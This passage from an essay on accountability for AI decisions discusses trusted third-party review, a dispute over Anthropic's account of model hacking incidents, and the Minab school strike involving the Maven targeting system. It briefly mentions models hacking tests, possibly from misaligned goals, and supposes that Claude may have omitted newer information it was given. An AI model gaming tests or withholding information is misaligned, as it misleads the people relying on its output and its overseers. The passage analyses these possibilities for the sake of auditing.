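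This resembles the Court of Justice's solution for trade secrets, in which a trusted party sees everything and the public learns the outcome. Unlike a court, however, METR can't compel disclosure. METR's reviewers were also asking about models in general, and an outsider who wants to know why an agent took one particular action usually has less information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the hacking incidents on the misconfigured tests rather than on misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Lawmakers reading that letter could not rerun the models to check its explanation.

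### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, though many teams can work at once.

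Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings as of 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

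These statements could all be true and still fit very different events. Claude may have had nothing to do with this target. It may have accurately summarised an old record that described the building as something else. Or it may have been given newer information and left it out. In the second case, the main fault would lie with whoever maintained the records or failed to check them. In the third, an auditor would also have to examine the model. "Over-reliance on AI" could describe either of these two cases, since it refers only to how people used the output.

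Palantir has an obvious interest in the answer, and a statement that there is no evidence of a fault is only as reliable as the search for that evidence. Amodei's statement is easier to accept, because a developer may well be unable to see how a military customer uses its model on classified work. But this makes the investigation difficult, because Anthropic has the researchers and tools to examine Claude's decisions, while the military has whatever record exists of what Claude received and produced.

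The legal duties described above don't help either, because the children's families can't use any of them to demand an explanation. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the rules on credit and banking don't apply to a missile strike. An investigator with the right clearance could still learn a good deal from the intelligence Maven held on the building, the model version, and the screen the approving officer saw. None of the three public accounts establishes whether the military kept all of that.
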